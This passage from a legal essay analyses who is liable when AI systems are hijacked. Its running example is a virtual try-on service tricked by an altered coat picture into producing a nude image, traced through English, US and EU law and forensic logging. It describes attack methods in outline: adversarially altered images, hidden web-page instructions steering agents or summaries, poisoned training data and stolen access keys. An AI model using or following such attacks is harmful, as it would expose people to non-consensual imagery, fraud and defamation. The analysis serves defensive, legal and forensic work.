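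The first reading seems better. The system produced what the attacker designed the picture to produce, and the attacker made an independent criminal decision, which is the reason for the knife rule. The reason for the autonomy rule is weaker here, since somebody is legally responsible even if nobody can find him. The comparison with a child also supports this reading, because if a stranger tricks a child into breaking a window, the stranger is responsible, and the parents' liability depends on how well they should have been supervising.

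The choice between the readings may matter less than it seems, because whether the shop could and should have prevented the misuse depends on much the same evidence as whether it could have foreseen the result. The readings differ mainly in their starting point, which in practice may depend on what each side can prove. The case looks like a malfunction until somebody finds the altered picture, so a shop that wants the more lenient rule needs evidence of an attacker.

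### General-purpose systems

The taskforce adds that the more general-purpose an AI system is, the more extreme the circumstances must be before its developer or deployer is liable for someone else's misuse. This helps the makers of the image encoder most, because other companies use it for many purposes, and does little for a fitting service that only puts clothes on people. Whittaker, in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*, reports that under the taskforce's statement, developers of narrowly targeted applications are likely to be liable for foreseeable harm, while developers of general-purpose models are mostly safe from claims about unforeseeable or insufficiently tested uses.

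A&O Shearman's *AI liability* calls the businesses between these developers and the public the "squeezed middle". The shop may have to compensate its customers but be unable to recover the money from its supplier, because the contract limits the supplier's liability. This is awkward in the try-on example because the weakness is in the encoder, the most general part of the system, which the shop may be unable to replace. The developer of the try-on model may not have made the encoder, but it chose it for a service that draws customers' bodies.

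The comparison with knives has limits. A&O Shearman point out that misuse of an AI model could do far more widespread damage. A knife manufacturer also loses control of its product once it is sold, while a deployer is still running its system when the harm occurs and can change it quickly. The exception for misuse that the defendant could have prevented therefore has much more scope for an online service than for a knife.

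In the taskforce's view, a developer that has issued updates to deal with risks is also more likely to have taken on a duty of care. A&O Shearman think this gives developers only a weak incentive to avoid issuing updates, since a developer that neglects them makes harm more likely and may breach a duty it owes anyway.

### Stolen buses and unlocked doors

An English court must decide whether the shop owed the shopper a duty of care before it considers whether the shop was careless. The UK Supreme Court's *Tindall and another v Chief Constable of Thames Valley Police* (2024) sets out the general rule that people must take care not to make others worse off, but usually have no duty to protect them from dangers that someone else created. In that case, police attended an accident on an icy road, put up a warning sign, then removed it and left. A fatal crash followed within half an hour. The court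 assumed that a driver who had crashed there earlier would have kept warning traffic if the police had not come. It accepted that discouraging another rescuer can make matters worse, but a victim's widow lost her claim because nothing showed that the police knew, or should have known, that they had done this.

The test is to compare what happened with what would have happened if the defendant had never begun the activity. For example, a driver who forgets the handbrake has only failed to do something, but the car would not have rolled down the hill if the driver had never taken it out. The shopper has a good argument on this test, because without the fitting service the altered file would have been a harmless picture of a coat. The shop's own system drew the image, so the shop did more than fail to rescue her.

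The shop would rely on the Court of Appeal's decision in *Topp v London Country Bus (South West) Ltd* (1993). A driver left a minibus in a lay-by, unlocked and with the key in the ignition, for a colleague who felt ill and did not come. The company knew the minibus was still there but did not collect it. That night, someone stole it and killed a cyclist. Although the company had made the theft very easy, the court found that it owed the cyclist no duty. One judge quoted the principle that a person at fault is not responsible for injury that a stranger "deliberately chooses to do".

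*Topp* fits a stolen access key better than an altered picture. A business that leaves its key in published code is like the company that left its bus unlocked, because in both cases a thief takes control. If one of the celebrities in the Storm-2139 images sued the customer whose key was stolen, the customer could rely on *Topp* in its defence. In the try-on example, the shop was still operating the model itself. The attacker is more like someone who switches a road sign so that the company's own driver, on his normal route, turns into a cycle path. The company's liability then depends on whether a careful driver would have noticed the switch.

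The victim's relationship with the defendant also matters. In *Stansbie v Troman* (1948), a decorator was liable after he left a customer's front door unlocked and a thief walked in and took a diamond bracelet. The decorator was working for the customer, while the cyclist was a stranger to the bus company. The shopper is in a similar position to the decorator's customer. If she had uploaded a photograph of her sister instead, the sister would be closer to the cyclist.

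A defendant who owes a duty may still not be liable for a crime if it was too unlikely. In the Court of Appeal's *Lamb v Camden LBC* (1981), a council had broken a water main and made a house unsafe to live in. Squatters moved into the empty house and caused nearly £30,000 of damage. The trial judge thought that squatters were foreseeable but not likely, and the council was not liable for the damage they did. Lord Reid had earlier suggested that the original wrongdoer should be liable for a third party's act only if that act was "very likely". Lord Denning rejected that test in *Lamb*, partly because nobody could say that a thief was very likely to try the decorator's door. He thought that such cases were questions of policy, including who should have guarded against the crime and who could insure against it.

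Under Lord Reid's test, the shop would probably win. The published evidence on altered garment pictures comes from researchers, and the chance that any one customer would choose such a picture is presumably tiny. Lord Denning's questions are less favourable to the shop, because the shopper could not have detected the alteration and the shop could insure against the result more easily than she could.

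She could also argue that the shop created a source of danger that the attacker then exploited. The taskforce thinks it "not impossible" for such a claim to succeed against a developer that knows what misuse of its system could do but releases it without suitable safeguards. It expects such cases to be rare. In *Begum v Maran* (2021), the Court of Appeal allowed a similar claim to continue against a company that had sold a ship for scrap, knowing it would probably end up in a dangerous Bangladeshi shipyard. According to the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright, the court saw the claim as an unusual extension of the law and decided only that it was arguable.

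### Would a precaution have worked?

The shopper also has to prove, on the balance of probabilities, that a reasonable precaution would have saved her. The laboratory results help with this, since the sturdier encoder cut the nudity rate for altered garment pictures from 56.2% to 1.2%. If it fails only on pictures that also defeat the ordinary one, it would have prevented

(56.2 − 1.2) / 56.2 ≈ 98%

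of the nude images, which is well over the 50% she needs. The case is weaker for SAFREE, the method that suppresses nudity during generation. By the same calculation, it would have prevented about 58% of the nude images in the painting task, and a shop could point out that a second checker still judged most of the outputs unsafe.

The final version of the taskforce's statement includes the principle of material contribution to damage, which may help a claimant when several parties were careless. *New tech old law part 2* (Bishop and Richards-Gaskin, 2026) describes the statement's example of two waste plants, one run by people and the other by an AI system. Both negligently discharge the same amount of waste into a river, and together they push the pollution above a threshold. The claimant may be able to recover from either plant by showing that it contributed materially to the harm, without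 proving that its waste alone made the difference.

The shopper does not need this principle against a shop that left out a precaution as effective as the sturdier encoder. Suppose instead that the developer and the shop each left out a different check, and that each check would have stopped 40% of attacks. Neither check alone would probably have stopped the attack, but both together would have stopped 64% of attacks if they worked independently. Her case resembles the river example, but both plants' waste was certainly in the river, while each missing check only increased the risk that the image would get through. English courts accept an increase in risk as enough to prove causation only in exceptional cases such as *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services*, and A&O Shearman note that the courts have not done so outside personal injury.

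The kind of harm she suffered may be a bigger obstacle than causation. English negligence law does not normally compensate distress alone, so she would also need to show, for example, a recognised psychiatric illness or a financial loss. She may have a better claim under data protection law, which the taskforce left out of its statement. That law allows compensation for distress, and the shop was processing her photograph when it made the nude image. The shop could still argue that it had taken appropriate security measures.

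Hijacked chatbots raise a different issue because the harm often comes from a false statement. According to A&O Shearman, the taskforce expects courts to treat a chatbot's statements as the company's own if the company presents the chatbot as speaking with its authority. A customer who relied on a discount code that an outsider had planted on the company's forum could therefore sue it for negligent misstatement. A claim for deceit would probably fail, since the company did not intend to mislead. In defamation, the taskforce looks at whether the defendant participated in or authorised the publication. A company that lets a chatbot post publicly in the course of its business would find it hard to deny having done so, even if an outsider had supplied the words.

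### Crime as a foreseeable hazard in American law

In the United States, negligence is mostly state law. According to the legal publication Lawfare, states differ in how they define and apply its elements. Ramakrishnan argues in a law review article that, until regulation becomes stronger, such law will largely govern the work of companies that develop general-purpose models.

Many courts draw on the *Restatement of Torts*, a summary of American law by the American Law Institute, whose second edition has two rules on intervening crime. Under section 448, a deliberate crime normally cuts off the liability of someone whose carelessness created the opportunity for it, unless that person should have realised that someone was likely to take advantage of the opportunity. Under section 449, the crime does not cut off liability if its likelihood is one of the hazards that made the conduct negligent.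 A locksmith who fits a faulty lock can't escape liability on the ground that a burglar opened it, since the lock was meant to keep burglars out.

American courts have applied this reasoning to vehicles. In *Ross v. Hartman* (1943), a driver left a truck unlocked in an alley in Washington with the key in it, and an unknown thief ran someone over within two hours. The facts closely resemble those of *Topp*, but the court held the owner liable. A local ordinance forbade leaving vehicles this way, and the court interpreted it as intended to prevent harm by thieves and meddlers. Other American courts have decided similar cases for the owner, especially where no law required drivers to remove the key.

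Earlier crimes can also create a duty. In *Kline v. 1500 Massachusetts Avenue* (1970), a landlord had let security decline while assaults and robberies increased in the building's shared hallways. When an intruder attacked a tenant, a federal appeals court held the landlord liable. The court stressed that the landlord knew about the crimes and that only the landlord could protect the hallways. A deployer has similar control over its model, and its customers cannot replace the encoder with a more robust one.

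### A published weakness with a known repair

Under these rules, the date of an attack matters. Before anyone had described altered garment pictures, a shop could argue that a reasonable business would not have considered the attacker's method. It might still be liable for having no check for nudity, because that check also guards against ordinary mistakes by the model. Once researchers publish the weakness, the attack is easier to foresee and to carry out. If an effective repair is also available, the shopper can argue under section 449 that the risk of such an attack is exactly what makes a shop negligent for not using the repair. If a court agrees, the shop cannot use the attacker's crime as a defence.

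The shop could still argue that the repair wasn't worth making. American judges sometimes apply a formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), under which leaving out a precaution is negligent if

B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of the harm without it, and L the size of the loss. (If the precaution only reduces the risk, P should be the reduction.) Suppose that a shop handles a million requests a year and that one garment picture in 10,000 is altered. At the laboratory rates, the 100 altered pictures would produce about 56 nude images with the ordinary encoder and one with the sturdier encoder. If each nude image does $5,000 worth of harm, the repair is worth about $275,000 a year. A shop with 10,000 requests a year would expect to prevent one image every two years or so, and could reasonably decline to spend very much.

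The burden of a precaution includes any loss of quality. The sturdier encoder kept garment results close to the originals but made face swaps noticeably worse, so the same paper is stronger evidence against a fitting service than against a face-swapping app. A small shop may never have read the paper. Courts compare a defendant with a reasonable business of its kind, and a clothes retailer would not normally follow research on image encoders, though the company that supplies the model should. The shop has much less excuse for ignoring a warning and a corrected version sent by its supplier.

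Many American states also restrict claims for negligently caused emotional harm when the claimant has no physical injury, so the shopper could prove carelessness and causation and still recover little or nothing.

### Does AB 316 allow a hijacking defence?

California's AB 316, which bars defendants from blaming an AI system's autonomy, took effect on 1 January 2026 as Civil Code section 1714.46. The law firm Baker Botts calls the ban "narrow but targeted".

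A defendant can still present other defences, including evidence about causation, foreseeability and anyone else's comparative fault. Legislators added wording to clarify this after the business groups TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce objected that the ban might exclude any evidence about an AI system. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 316* (2025) lists "adversarial inputs" among the reasons automated systems can make critical errors, so the legislature had at least some notice of attacks like the one on the shop. The analysis found no examples of defendants succeeding by blaming an autonomous AI.

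The shop can therefore still plead a genuine hijacking, because the statute allows evidence of the attacker's fault. But it can't call an unexplained failure a hijacking, because arguing that the model must have gone wrong somehow amounts to the defence that the statute forbids.

Attacks on AI agents could be harder to classify because the agent may work out the method itself. Suppose an attacker hides a vague instruction in a web page telling a company's agent to raise money, and the agent responds by devising a fraud against the company's customers. The company could blame the attacker for planting the instruction, but AB 316 should prevent it from arguing that it isn't responsible because the agent chose the method. The attacker also used AI, so he could not make that argument either.

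In California, a defendant can save a lot of money by showing that someone else was also at fault, because each defendant pays only its own percentage of the damages for losses such as distress and humiliation. In *Weidenfeller v. Star & Garter* (1991), a man attacked in a bar's car park sued the bar for poor security. The jury assigned 75% of the fault to the attacker, 20% to the bar and 5% to the victim, and an appeals court held that the bar owed only 20% of these damages. If a jury valued the shopper's distress at $100,000 and assigned 75% of the fault to the attacker and 25% to the shop, she would get $25,000 from the shop and probably nothing from an attacker she can't find.

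AB 316 bars defendants from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously, which gives them more reason to blame an attacker. If a shop's poor model produced the nude image without any attack, the shop might have to pay the whole $100,000, so it would save $75,000 by persuading the jury that an attacker was involved. Courts should therefore expect good evidence of an attacker before assigning him a share of the fault.

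### Section 230 and AI speech

A deployer sued in the United States may also claim immunity under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act. This federal law prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided, which protects a social network, for example, from many lawsuits over its users' posts. The protection does not cover content that the service is responsible, even "in part", for creating or developing.

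Henderson and colleagues examine how this law might apply to harmful AI speech. They also examine liability for defamation, for speech that forms part of a crime, and for wrongful death. They conclude that the answer depends on a system's technical design, and they separately consider a plain general-purpose model, a system that only quotes existing text, one that looks up documents before it answers, and one that its developer has adjusted with human feedback. They see many obstacles to holding anyone liable for AI speech, including the difficulty of proving a guilty state of mind when the words come from software. They oppose blanket immunity but warn against very broad liability, and they want the law to encourage investment in specific safety measures.

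Their main example is a chatbot that invents an accusation. An early version of ChatGPT falsely stated that Lemley, one of the three researchers, had been found liable for misappropriating trade secrets. They write that such inventions result from how language models work, not from bad inputs. A hijack does depend on a bad input, so the deployer has a better argument for immunity. It can say that the harmful part of the output was information that the attacker provided.

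That argument is strongest when the system repeats an attacker's words. If a company's chatbot quotes a forum comment about a false discount and identifies it as a comment, the company is acting much like a search engine. The argument is weaker if the chatbot turns the comment into a promise of its own. It is weaker still in the try-on example, where the attacker supplied a file that looks like a coat and the shop's system drew the naked body. In *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), a federal appeals court held that a website loses its immunity if it contributes materially to what makes the content unlawful. The shop would say that only the attacker contributed the nudity, and the shopper would point out that no nude picture of her existed until the shop's service made one.

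Drawing the line at quotation could also discourage companies from having their chatbots check and rewrite material from outsiders, because they might lose protection that they would keep by passing it on unchanged. Henderson and colleagues warn courts to consider which designs their rulings will encourage.

Later rulings have mostly made immunity look less certain. In *Gonzalez v. Google* (2023), the Supreme Court declined to decide whether Section 230 protects recommendation algorithms, but Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested at the hearing that it would not protect text composed by AI. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a federal appeals court held that TikTok's recommendation of a dangerous video to a ten-year-old was the company's own speech, which Section 230 did not protect. If choosing which of other people's videos to show counts as a company's own speech, generating a new picture seems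 an even clearer case. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a case over the death of a teenager who had used a companion chatbot, a federal judge in Florida let negligence and product liability claims proceed, though the company had not relied on Section 230 in asking her to dismiss them.

Some members of Congress want to settle the matter by statute. A 2023 Senate bill, the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act, would have made clear that Section 230 immunity does not cover generative AI, but it did not become law. More recently, Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that senators from both parties have called for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models when someone misuses them. Such a law could remove much of the protection that developers now have when a criminal intervenes. If it covered every "user" without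 regard to fault, it could also make a shop liable even though it had taken every reasonable precaution, or even the shopper who uploaded the picture.

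## Strict liability in Europe when an attacker exploits a weakness

Under negligence law, the shop in the try-on example can defend itself by showing that it was careful, and in California it can pay less by showing that an attacker shared the fault. Neither argument would work against a claim under the EU's new law on defective products, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024). The directive covers software, makes manufacturers liable without fault, and does not reduce their liability when an outsider helped to cause the harm. But it compensates only a few kinds of harm, so a shopper who suffers humiliation but no illness would get nothing.

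### When the new rules start

The directive covers products that a company first supplies in the EU on or after 9 December 2026. The original text covered only products first supplied after that date, and the 1985 directive continued to apply only to products supplied before it, so neither covered a product first supplied on the day itself. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) closed this gap in May.

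A directive takes effect through national laws, which all 27 member states must have in place by 9 December. Only about a third had published draft bills by June, according to *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a review by the law firm Jones Day. In a country that misses the deadline, the shopper could not normally enforce the directive against the shop, because directives bind states and not private companies. Her court would still have to interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as it could.

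A fitting service launched in 2025 stays under the 1985 rules, which left it unclear whether software was a product. The new rules apply only if someone substantially modifies the service, which can happen through a software update. Unless product safety law sets a different test, an update counts only if it changes the product in a way the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee and creates a new or greater hazard. Adding a feature that turns customers' photographs into videos might count, but replacing the image encoder with a more robust one would not, because it lowers the risk.

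### Product and manufacturer

The directive defines software as a product. According to its recitals, the explanatory notes before the articles, this applies whether people install the software or use it online. The fitting service therefore counts as a product, although it probably would not under English law. But information is not a product, so the shopper cannot claim that the nude image itself is defective. She has to show that the software that generated it was unsafe. This distinction is harder to apply to a chatbot that gives a false answer, because its maker can argue that the answer is only information.

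A manufacturer is anyone who develops a product, has someone else develop it, or presents itself as the maker by putting its own name or trademark on it. A shop that rents the whole service but gives it the shop's name, without mentioning a supplier, would probably count as the manufacturer. If its website makes clear that another company made the software, the shop may be only a distributor. It would then be liable only if the shopper asked who was responsible and the shop failed to name a responsible company in the EU or its own supplier within a month.

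The developers of the try-on model and the encoder may also be liable, as manufacturers of defective components. The shopper can claim the full amount from any company that is liable, and no contract can limit what it owes her. A company that pays can then try to recover money from the others, although the directive lets a small software company agree with its business customers that they will not seek money from it.

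Many try-on models and encoders are free to download. The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, so a university group that published a model this way would owe the shopper nothing. A shop that builds a commercial service on the model is liable for defects in the model as well as in the rest of the service. A small retailer that uses a free model may therefore have nobody to share the compensation with.

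### Is a model that can be hijacked defective?

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public at large is entitled to expect or that the law requires. In deciding this, courts consider foreseeable uses of the product and any cybersecurity rules that affect its safety. According to the recitals, a cybersecurity weakness can make a product defective.

Not every weakness makes a product defective. Somebody with enough time and skill can probably fool any image model, and the public is not entitled to perfection. But people can reasonably expect a service that shows customers wearing coats not to generate nude images of them when they upload what looks like a picture of a coat. A warning on the website would not help the shop much, because under the recitals a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe.

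The laboratory results support the shopper, because altered garment pictures produced nudity more than half the time with the ordinary encoder and rarely with the sturdier one. The shop would point out that, under the directive, a product is not defective merely because a better one exists, so the shopper would have to argue that the ordinary encoder was itself not safe enough. Its high failure rate supports that argument more than the comparison with the sturdier one does, although the rate applies only to altered pictures, which may be very rare.

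### The attacker's contribution

When a defect and a third party's act together cause damage, Article 13 does not allow a court to reduce the manufacturer's liability because the third party contributed. The recitals give the example of someone exploiting a cybersecurity vulnerability. In the Californian example, the shop owed only its 25% share of the damages, but if a European court awarded €100,000 for an injury that the directive covers, the shop would owe all of it. The shop could then try to find the attacker and recover some of the money from him.

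This rule applies only if the product is defective, so the shop has more reason to dispute the defect than who caused the damage. Its best argument is that the attack was sophisticated enough to defeat any reasonably safe service. The altered file could support that argument by showing how much skill the attack required.

A court can reduce the damages if the injured person was at fault. A shopper who uploads a normal-looking coat picture has not been careless. If she knows what the picture will do and uses it to undress her sister, the sister is the injured person, and the shopper's conduct, as that of a third party, does not reduce the shop's liability. The shop could still argue that failing under deliberate abuse does not by itself make the service defective. Foreseeable use includes some misuse, but the examples in the recitals are lapses of concentration and the behaviour of children,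 not deliberate abuse.

### Where a claim for humiliation fails

The directive lists the kinds of damage that it covers. Applied to hijacked systems, the list has these results:

| Loss | Covered by the directive? |
|---|---|
| The shopper's humiliation, without a medically recognised illness | No |
| A medically recognised psychological illness caused by the image | Yes |
| The invasion of her privacy | Not by itself |
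| Private photographs that a hijacked AI agent deletes | Yes, if the owner suffers a financial loss, such as the cost of recovery |
| Money that a customer loses through a false offer planted in a chatbot | Not by itself |
| The shop's lost sales and damaged reputation | No |

The recitals describe psychological damage as medically recognised and certified harm that affects the victim's general health and could require treatment. The shopper needs a diagnosis of such harm to claim for therapy and lost income, and for her suffering if national law allows it. She needs it even if the defect is obvious and nobody disputes that it produced the image.

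This limit is serious because Chen and colleagues designed their attack to embarrass a service, and most of its victims would probably be upset rather than ill. The shop cannot use the directive to recover its own losses from the developer either, since only natural persons can claim, so it would have to rely on its contract. The shopper keeps any claim they have under data protection law, or under national laws on privacy and the use of a person's image.

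### Disclosure and presumptions

If the shopper does have a diagnosis, she still has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but the shop and its supplier hold most of the technical evidence. If she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court must order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence it has, as far as is necessary and proportionate. The nude image and her account history might be enough to make the claim plausible. The order can require the shop to compile new documents from its records, such as a list of similar complaints. If the evidence includes trade secrets, the court can restrict who sees it.

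The shop can also ask for evidence. If it shows why it needs the coat picture, the court can require the shopper to hand over the file from her phone, which may be the only surviving copy.

The court must presume that the service was defective in any of these situations:

- The shop fails to disclose evidence as required.
- The service breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of damage that the shopper suffered. According to the recitals, this includes lacking the means to keep logs that the law requires.
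- An obvious malfunction during foreseeable use caused the damage.

The recitals' example of an obvious malfunction is a glass bottle that explodes in ordinary use. A fitting service that returns a nude image when given a picture of a coat looks similar. The generator accurately followed the encoder's output, so the shop could argue that the software did not malfunction, but the shopper used the whole service, which did fail.

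The shop may rebut any of these presumptions. Proof that an attacker altered the coat picture might not be enough, because the weakness the attacker exploited may itself be the defect. Finding the altered file greatly helps a careful shop defend a negligence claim, but under the directive the shop also has to show that a service as safe as the public is entitled to expect could have failed in the same way.

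Once she has established a defect, the court presumes that it caused the damage if the damage is of a kind that such a defect typically causes. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove the defect or the causal link, she has to show only that it is likely. The recitals give the example of claims in which a claimant would otherwise have to explain the inner workings of an AI system. The shop could still present medical evidence that a single image, which perhaps only she saw, did not cause her illness.

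A defendant can disclose only what it has, and the directive does not harmonise the rules on getting evidence from third parties. If the shop rents its service, the supplier probably has the old version of the model, so the shopper would be better off suing both the shop and the supplier.

### The remaining defences

A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after it supplied the product. But a company that can still update its software remains liable for defects that its updates cause, and for harm that results from a lack of updates needed to keep the product safe. The directive does not oblige anyone to issue updates, but a manufacturer that could have fixed a dangerous weakness and did not may have to pay for the resulting harm.

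Another defence is available if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. The test is the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, not what the shop knew. Because Chen and colleagues published their attack in 2025, a shop that had never heard of it could not use this defence, although its ignorance might help it in a negligence case. Member states may abolish the defence for particular types of product.

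German law suggests that a developer could not escape liability by arguing that no test would have found the particular poison an attacker put in its training data. In 1995, Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected the equivalent defence from a company whose mineral water bottle had exploded because of a tiny crack. The court reasoned that the industry knew bottles could have such cracks, even if nobody could have found the one in that bottle. Researchers have described poisoned models for years, so a court could apply the same reasoning to them.

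### The AI Act's rules on resisting attacks

Article 15 of the AI Act sets a security standard for high-risk AI systems, which must resist outsiders who try to change their behaviour or output by exploiting weaknesses. Where appropriate, the provider must take measures against poisoned training data, tampered pre-trained components and inputs designed to make the model err. Researchers have used largely the same methods to hide tasks in classifiers and to make a model undress people in images by giving it pictures of coats.

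The EU postponed these duties through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus. The delay is up to 16 months, according to ComplexDiscovery's *EU rewrites the AI Act's clock and bans nudification tools*. The duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to sensitive uses listed in the AI Act, such as employment and education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI covered by other EU product safety laws. The European Parliament had proposed the same dates in a press release, *Artificial Intelligence Act*.

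Article 15 would not bind the shop, because a virtual fitting service is not on the list of high-risk uses. Emotion recognition is on the list, but the specific measures in Article 15 might not have stopped Ghorbel and colleagues from using emotion-recognition models to identify people, because they altered neither the training data nor the pictures.

Once the duties apply, breaking them could make a product liability claim easier to prove. The court would presume a defect if the duty was meant to prevent the kind of injury the claimant suffered.

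### The ban on nudification systems

The Digital Omnibus also added a ban that could affect the shop. The European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026) gives the start date as 2 December. The ban covers AI systems that produce realistic images of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of the person in sexually explicit activities, without that person's explicit consent. It also covers child sexual abuse material. Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and adds that the grace period for marking the output of older AI systems ended on the same day.

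The ban treats providers and deployers differently. Under the AI Act, a provider puts an AI system on the market or into service under its own name, and a deployer uses one professionally. A shop that built its own fitting service is probably a provider, while a shop that rents a ready-made one may be only a deployer.

A deployer breaks the ban only if it uses a system in order to make the forbidden images. The recitals exclude accidental generation and lawful use of a system whose provider should have added better safeguards. A shop that rents a fitting service to show people in coats would therefore not break the ban.

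A provider breaks the ban if the system's purpose is to make such images. It also breaks the ban if the images are a foreseeable and reproducible result that requires no significant technical modification, and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent them and to correct observed or reported misuse.

The recitals give try-on applications as an example of what the ban does not cover, provided they expose no intimate parts or the person has consented to the exposure. The shopper consented only to a picture of herself in a coat, so if an attacker defeats the safeguards, the provider cannot rely on this exception and has to meet the ban's general test.

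The nude image is probably a foreseeable result now that researchers have published the method, and an attack that works more than half the time is reproducible. The phrase "significant technical modification" more naturally refers to changes to the system, and the attacker changed only the coat picture. The provider could still argue that altering the picture qualifies because it takes expert work.

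The outcome would then depend on the safeguards, which the article says must "reliably prevent" the images. According to the recitals, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and prevent the images or sufficiently reduce their likelihood, allowing for foreseeable ways around them. This difference matters to a provider that has installed the sturdier encoder, since 1.2% of outputs from altered pictures still contained nudity. Its defence would rest on the recitals, which help courts interpret a law but cannot override it. The Commission has published draft guidelines on the ban, and Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026) reports that people can comment on them until 8 January 2027.

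A successful attack therefore does not prove that the provider broke the ban. The provider must also correct reported misuse, including ways around its safeguards. If the shopper complains and the provider finds the altered picture but changes nothing, it will find the next image much harder to defend. A provider whose system undresses people in response to plain requests, as Grok did, could hardly claim that its safeguards were adequate.

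It is less clear that the ban applies to the attacker, who neither supplies the system nor runs it. Prosecutors would probably have to use ordinary criminal law.

The fines do not go to the shopper in the image, but a breach might help her claim damages. If the ban counts as a mandatory safety rule under the product liability directive, a court would have to presume that any system that breached it was defective. The recitals of the Digital Omnibus support this reading, since they describe such systems as a severe risk to health and safety that can cause lasting psychological harm. The shopper would still need a diagnosis of psychological harm to claim damages for it.

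### Google's AI summaries in Munich

The directive does not protect reputations, but national law can. On 28 May 2026, a regional court in Munich ruled against Google over its AI Overviews, the summaries that appear with search results. One summary had wrongly described a publishing house as running subscription scams (Vetrugno, 2026, *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*). The ruling prohibits Google from repeating false claims about two publishing companies, with fines of up to €250,000 for each violation.

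German courts had usually treated search engines as intermediaries, which have to act only after someone tells them about a clear violation. A Munich court held that the summaries in Google's AI Overviews were Google's own statements and that Google was directly liable for them. PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* reports the court's reasons, which were that the summaries had their own wording, that they contained claims found in none of the sources, and that treating them like search results would leave victims with no legal remedy.

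Google argued that users could check the sources. According to Canadian Lawyer's *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling*, the court replied that each summary made sense on its own and that Google was undercutting its own feature by portraying it as untrustworthy.

The false claims in this case came from Google's system, and there is no sign that anyone planted them. Suppose instead that a rival posts on a forum that the publisher runs scams, and the summary repeats it as fact. The court's first reason still applies, because Google's system generated the wording of the summary. The second does not, because the claim is in a source. The third is weaker, because the publisher could sue the rival, although that would help little if the post was anonymous. A court could still hold Google liable on the first reason alone, since readers would see the accusation as coming from Google's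 system.

Google would have a better argument if the summary quoted the post and attributed it to a forum user, because this is closer to an ordinary search result. If the rival instead hid instructions in a web page telling the model to make the accusation, the publisher's case would be stronger, because a reader who followed the link might find nothing about scams on the visible page, and the claim would seem to come only from Google.

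The ruling is an interim injunction, and Security Management reports that Google will appeal. Even if the ruling survives, it may only stop further harm from hijacked systems. A German court can order a company to stop making a false statement even if the company was not at fault, but damages normally require fault. A publisher seeking damages from the deployer of a hijacked system would still have to show that the deployer should have prevented the attack.

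## Logs as evidence of who chose an output

A shop that blames an attacker for a nude image needs evidence that the attacker exists, which a shopper can check if they suspect the claim is an excuse. In the Californian example, that evidence was worth $75,000 to the shop. Most of the evidence would have to come from records the service made when it handled the request.

### What the shop would have to keep

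For the try-on example, the useful records are:

- The exact files that the shopper uploaded, saved before the software resizes or compresses them, since either could damage the alteration.
- The account, access key, network address and time of the request.
- The version of each component, including the image encoder, along with the settings and any standing instructions.
- The random seed, which is the number that determines the noise the picture starts from.
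- The score from each filter, and not just whether the request passed.
- A hash of the image that the service returned, to serve as its fingerprint.

An ordinary website log would record the account, IP address and time, but probably not the files or the random seed. *HANSARD* (2026), a design for investigating groups of AI agents, proposes storing the seed, the sampling settings, hashes of the model versions and every response from an outside tool, so that investigators can run the events again.

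A shop that rents its AI service cannot collect all of this evidence. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) sorts investigators by what they can access. In its example, a financial firm's AI assistant starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product. The model's developer can check the training data for poisoning. The firm can examine its logs, its instructions to the assistant and the documents the assistant read, but not the model itself. An outside regulator may see only inputs and outputs and have to experiment on a substitute model, which supports much weaker conclusions.

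Dehghantanha and Homayoun also warn that suppliers can update a model without telling anyone, and that investigators lack a good way to prove which version was running on a given day. A shop could partly protect itself by running the same few test pictures with the same seeds every day and keeping the results. A sudden change in the results would suggest that the supplier had updated something.

### Six explanations for one image

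The table sets out what would support or undermine each explanation of a nude image that seems to come from the shop.

| Explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| The shopper wanted the image | She made several failed attempts first, or has software for altering pictures | Unrelated customers uploaded the same file and complained |
| An attacker planted the coat picture | The same file is on a public website, and a clean copy produces a coat | The file is identical to the retailer's original |
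| A thief used the shop's access key | The supplier has a record of the request, but the shop does not | The request came through the shop's website from a customer's account |
| Someone poisoned the model | The same files produce nudity in the shop's model but not in a clean model of the same design | The clean model produces nudity too |
| Someone forged the shop's mark | Neither the shop nor its supplier has a matching request, and the watermark's serial number belongs to another picture | Rerunning a logged request reproduces the image |
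| The model failed by itself | Ordinary coat pictures produce nudity about as often | The nudity disappears when a clean copy replaces the uploaded file |

The hardest cases to tell apart are a shopper who wanted the image and one who fell for a planted picture, because in both the log records one account uploading one altered file. The best evidence is usually outside that entry. If the shop searches its log for the file's hash and finds that six unrelated customers uploaded it, a planted picture becomes much more likely. An attacker could defeat this search by giving each visitor to a website a slightly different alteration, so that each copy has a different hash. Investigators would then have to search for pictures that look alike.

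More than one explanation of an output can be true. Users of the Storm-2139 tools allegedly had stolen keys and also wanted the images. A planted picture may succeed partly because the supplier recently replaced a robust encoder with a weaker one.

### Rerunning the request with a clean picture

The best way to find out whether the coat picture caused the nudity is to change the picture and nothing else:

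1. The investigator loads the version of the service that handled the request, with the same settings.
2. The investigator runs the logged files with the logged seed. The result should match the image that the shopper received, apart from small differences between computers.
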